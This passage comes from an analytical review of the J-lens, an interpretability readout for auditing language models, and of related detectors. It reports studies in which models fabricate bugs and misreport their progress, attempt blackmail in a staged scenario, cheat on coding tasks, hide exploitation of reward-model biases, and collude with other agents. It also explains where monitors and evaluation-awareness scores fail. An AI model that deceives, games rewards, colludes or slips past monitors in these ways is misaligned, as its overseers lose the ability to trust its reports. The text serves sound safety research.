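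Another experiment in the same paper has a better control. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when interrupted partway through a task. They then scored progress reports it wrote without interruption in 27 cases where an agent had faked a software bug. A report scored 0 if it openly admitted the fabrication and 1 if it presented the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and ablating 176 vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. The same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the increase. On a second benchmark, a similar ablation made both models more deceptive, so part of that effect was not specific to the training.

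Even with such a control, the blackmail experiment would provide little evidence about how often the model would attempt blackmail in real use. In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The 7% rate was also measured with 28 directions removed from the model, and an intact model that believes the emails are genuine may attempt blackmail at a different rate.

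### Telling deception from error

Other cases in the paper come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model searched a codebase for a bug, failed to find one, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" where the model changed its plan, and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

When misconduct is visible in the transcript, the readout isn't needed to detect it, but it can add evidence that the model represented the bug as fake, which would distinguish a lie from a mistake. That evidence is weak here because each case is a single transcript, with no count of how often "fake" or "panic" appears in honest coding sessions.

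A suspicious word can also come from the prompt. In another case, a tool returned a wrong answer and the model quietly replaced it with the right one. The word "hiding" appeared in the lens before the tool had returned anything. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

The lens was more useful on a puzzling transcript from Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent gave the model made-up search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. Within the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda writes that this explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading. Researchers could test it by making the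 search results more or less suspicious and checking whether the model's replies change.

### Models trained to misbehave

If researchers train a model to misbehave, they know what a readout ought to find. Anthropic's researchers tried the J-lens on two such models. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and they compared four versions of it:

- a baseline with no training on cheating
- a version fine-tuned on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat
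- a version that then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and became misaligned in other ways too
- a version that then had safety training, which only partly fixed the problem.

The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top 10 at the start of the response. These words almost never did so in the baseline but often did in the other three versions, especially when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I". On prompts unrelated to coding, no version showed a signal.

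The baseline shows that the lens doesn't produce "trick" for all code. But the words were already common in the version of the model trained only on the documents, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. "Secretly" may therefore reflect the subject of the training text as much as a disposition to act on it. A useful control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same cheats but lead it to avoid them.

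The other model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 on recipe requests, questions about the model itself, and unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared there for a baseline model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

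Nanda finds this result very impressive because many researchers had taken a while to uncover the objective by other means. But the two words appeared among others such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and they are easier to pick out if you already know the objective.

Results like these may not carry over to models whose faults arise by accident. Nanda suspects that narrow fine-tuning can make a model represent its training topic in every context. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which also uses the J-lens on deliberately trained models, concludes that the training method strongly affects how interpretable these models are.

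### "Damn"

One readout seems to show a model reacting to its own failure. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked a model to copy a sentence while not thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested 40 concepts on both the finished model and its base version, which had no assistant training. The forbidden concept reached the J-lens's top 5 in nearly every trial.

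"Damn" also reached the top 5 in 82% of trials with the finished model and 30% with the base model. Words beginning with "fail" did so in 93% and 17% of trials, respectively. When the instruction was to think about the concept, neither "damn" nor the "fail" words ever appeared in either model.

The researchers suggest only tentatively that the model noticed its failure. They point out that the instruction not to think about something could produce these words whether or not the model fails. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the model almost never succeeded. In a related experiment, telling the model that a concept was irrelevant kept the concept out of the lens readout more often. Researchers could use that wording to compare trials where the concept appeared with trials where it didn't, to check whether "damn" follows the failure.

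Even if it does, the word may not affect the model's behaviour. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, so there was no difference in behaviour for "damn" to explain.

### Testing a score for evaluation awareness

Anthropic's evaluation-awareness score, based on "fictional" and "simulation", passed several checks on Claude Opus 4.6. Steering the model towards "test" or "ordinary conversation" moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluation sets tried. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all eleven sets tried, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

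Only ten of sixteen sets of evaluations scored above ordinary conversations with Claude. "Fictional" also often ranked high when the model was playing a character, which has nothing to do with being tested. A high score on one transcript is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

A proper test requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model recognised it as an evaluation. The model's own statements are a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* quotes UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.5% and 11.0%.

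That paper avoids the problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer when it believes it is being evaluated, and not to discuss evaluation in its reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of responses. This rose to 94.3% when the system prompt said that the conversation was an evaluation, and fell to 0.0% when it said that the conversation was not. The sign seems to follow the model's belief, at least when the prompt states whether the model is being evaluated.

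The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. They used 22 J-lens scores, ten linear probes and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation. The table gives the AUROC on four sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Best J-lens score | Anthropic's J-lens score | Best probe | Activation oracle |
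|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| Evaluation-awareness benchmark (EvalAwareBench) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Evaluation-awareness prompts (Triggers) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Even the best median, 0.717, is inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 22 scores after seeing the labels. The BBH results are also suspect, because the prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

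In other ways the test may be too harsh. The model might recognise an evaluation only once it starts reasoning, after the point where the researchers read its activations. They also fitted the lens on the original model, before training changed it. The sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test, but was rare on most sets of harmful requests. "Fictional" fits a staged email better than an exam question, which may be why Anthropic's score was little better than chance.

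The same study shows that a direction that works well for steering can be useless for detection. Adding one direction to the activations raised the rate of the sign on harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, but the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485 as a detector, where 0.5 is chance.

Training had also reduced how often the model remarked on test-like questions, from 44.5% to 11.0% on BBH, but the sign still appeared in 63.2% of its answers. Training against a readout may similarly change the readout without changing the behaviour.

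A readout also needs to do better than reading the transcript. In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader described a test on a small Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. A J-lens detector had an AUROC of 0.746, and a classifier based on word frequencies in the text had 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

The reader also applied the labels to matching prompts without hints, where there was nothing to detect. The lens still scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The reader calls this chance, but the whole interval is above 0.5, so some of the detector's success probably came from differences between the questions.

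### Collusion between agents

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applied the lens to groups of four AI agents working on a shared task. In half the runs, two agents had private instructions to work against the task. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, for all four agents.

Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the J-lens's top 10 in at least one of 20 layers. When the same agents had honest instructions, 33 of 100 did. Words of remorse, such as "apologize" and "regret", separated the groups more clearly, appearing for 51 agents when they colluded and 3 when they had honest instructions.

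Some of this gap arises because Molinari and Bettineschi chose words that were unusually common in the colluders' own readouts, so a fair estimate would need new scenarios. The colluders' prompts also told them to collude, so "mislead" might reflect the instructions rather than a plan the model had adopted. Agents that receive the same instructions but refuse to follow them would be a good comparison.

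A card-game experiment provides evidence that a model uses the information a readout finds. One agent hid the card count in casual remarks, and its partner had to work out whether the count was negative, neutral or hot. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped "Negative" and "HOT" in the partner's activations everywhere except the position that produced the answer. At 1.25 times ordinary strength, the swap raised the share of negative hands that the partner read as hot from 2% to 57%. Swapping random pairs of words left the share at 2% or less.

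A swap that truly exchanged the two concepts should also turn hot hands negative. But in an ordinary swap, none of the 42 hot hands turned negative, and 90% stayed hot. The swap may have pushed the partner towards "hot" without exchanging the two meanings.

Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. When all agents had the same role, its average AUROC over four models was 0.921, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. When agents had different roles, such as developer and reviewer, the detector's average fell to 0.519 and the probes' to 0.729.

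The detector assumes that honest agents have no special reason to share concepts in pairs, and that assumption fails when agents have different roles. The scenarios with different roles also provided only one observation per agent. But the detector still averaged 0.781 in the same-role scenarios when it had one observation per agent, so the different roles are probably the bigger problem.

A simpler detector, which scored a fixed list of words such as "secret" and "fraud", averaged 0.745 in the same-role scenarios. Its results ranged from 0.395 on one model to 0.984 on another, so a word list that works on one model can fail on another.

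### When the behaviour is rare

A detector can have good error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Consider an invented example, in which a readout detects 90% of deceptive transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 transcripts:

- 100 are deceptive, and the readout flags 90 of them
- 99,900 are honest, and the readout flags 4,995 of them
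- the readout flags 5,085 in total, so a flag is right 90/5,085 = 1.8% of the time.

A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 deceptive transcripts and about 250 honest ones, so 24% of the transcripts that both checks flag would be deceptive. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, but two readouts that both depend on the model's token vectors may well make some of the same errors.

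The starting probability has an even larger effect. If an auditor has reason to think a transcript has a 20% chance of being deceptive, a flag from the same readout raises that chance to 82%.

Real audits can involve rates as low as the one in the example. In the comparison between Anthropic's evaluation-awareness score and natural-language autoencoders, the autoencoders had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions, or 0.2%. The score had an AUROC of 0.853. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 44% of the flagged positions. It would produce about 86 correct alarms and 4,700 false ones, so 1.8% of alarms would again be correct.

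### What silence shows

A clean readout is more reassuring if the method detects most real cases. If it detects 90% of deception, a clean result lowers the transcript's chance of being deceptive from 20% to 2.6%. If it detects only 30%, the chance falls to 15.6%. Nobody has measured this detection rate for spontaneous misconduct in deployed models, and there are several reasons to expect a J-lens to miss some of it.

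A model may handle well-practised tasks without the J-space, as Claude did when it broke lines at the right width. Verb tense is another example. When Claude read sentences in the past tense, the output of a linear probe for tense rose by six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the probe's J-space component. The word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's ranking. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour could also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough.

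The J-lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name. Even "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and whoever reads the list has to put them together.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. If "user" and "deceive" appear together, the activations might represent a plan to deceive the user or a suspicion that the user is deceiving the model. An auditor who sees both words could therefore still miss a plan to deceive the user.

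What a readout shows also depends on where in the transcript it is taken. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens's top 25 at any one comma included only about six of the words it had read so far. A suspicion the model formed early in a transcript may therefore be missing from the position an auditor checks, even though the model can still retrieve it from earlier positions through attention.

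Finally, some readouts make no sense to the people reading them. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether these are noise, concepts without single-token names, or meaningful content they fail to recognise, so an auditor can't count the positions that produce them as free of concerning content.

### What other decoders add

Sparse autoencoders are not limited to concepts with single-token names, because they learn their directions from activations rather than the vocabulary. Nanda expects them to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, but also more unimportant ones. The autoencoders take more computation to train, and someone has to work out what each direction means from examples, which can introduce further errors.

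Free-text decoders, such as natural-language autoencoders and activation oracles, can describe relations as well as concepts. The main risk is that they confabulate, adding plausible details that are not in the activation. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes the activation and a second, trained with it, reconstructs the activation from the description. The second model can learn to use ungrounded details, so accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true.

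A decoder's fluent answers can also make it hard to tell how little it extracts from the activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the activation oracle's best median AUROC was 0.632, while the same model without the fine-tuning reached 0.580 when given the same activations and questions.

Anthropic's researchers tried to reduce confabulation with an *oracle lens*, which describes an activation in short phrases. They trained the reconstructing part first, then froze it so that it couldn't adapt to false details. At a point in the blackmail scenario where the J-lens showed only "black", the oracle lens produced phrases about blackmailing the executive by exposing his affair. The phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in rescaled activations, leaving most of it unexplained.

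The researchers also compared three of these tools in an automated audit. An investigator model assessed 18 claims about six transcripts, and a judge scored its answers and evidence from 0 to 10. The J-lens scored modestly higher than sparse autoencoders in four comparisons and lower in one. It scored about the same as natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts but much lower on the other two (4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9).

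One of those two was the conversation with the unexpected Russian reply. In the other, a user showed Claude a function that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number, and Claude answered 42. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The investigator lost points for calling the evidence that Claude suspected a test suggestive but far from conclusive, though its caution seems reasonable given those three words. The correct answers for all six transcripts came from a study that used natural-language autoencoders, so the scores can't show that the autoencoders are more accurate.

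### Matching the claim to the evidence

Anthropic's researchers consider the J-lens a useful addition to audits but do not think monitoring the J-space is enough. They suggest using the lens to flag transcripts for review, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. Nanda would use it mainly at the start of an investigation, to generate hypotheses that other methods can test, and expects many false positives if it is used to monitor for hidden deception. If the lens showed a sign that a model was aware of being evaluated but had not said so, Nanda would consider such awareness moderately more likely. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods for studying model internals are adequate for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

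The base-rate figures support Nanda's approach. A flag is much more likely to be correct when there is already a reason to suspect the transcript. Routine monitoring would need either a far lower false-alarm rate or a practical way to check thousands of flags.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information that a scenario is staged | The readout separates new staged scenarios from genuine ones with matched subject and wording |
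| The model is disposed to say that the scenario is staged | When researchers interrupt the model and ask, its answers agree with the readout across many transcripts |
| Recognising the test changed the model's behaviour | Removing the concept changes the behaviour, while removing unrelated concepts or banning the words from the output does not |
| The model has a hidden objective | The words are missing from a comparable model without the objective, the behaviour follows the objective on new prompts, and changing the concept changes the behaviour |
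| The readout can monitor deployed models | Researchers have measured its detection and false-alarm rates on new cases, at a realistic base rate |
| The model did not recognise the test | The readout reliably detects recognition in similar cases where the model is known to have it, and a different kind of method also finds nothing |
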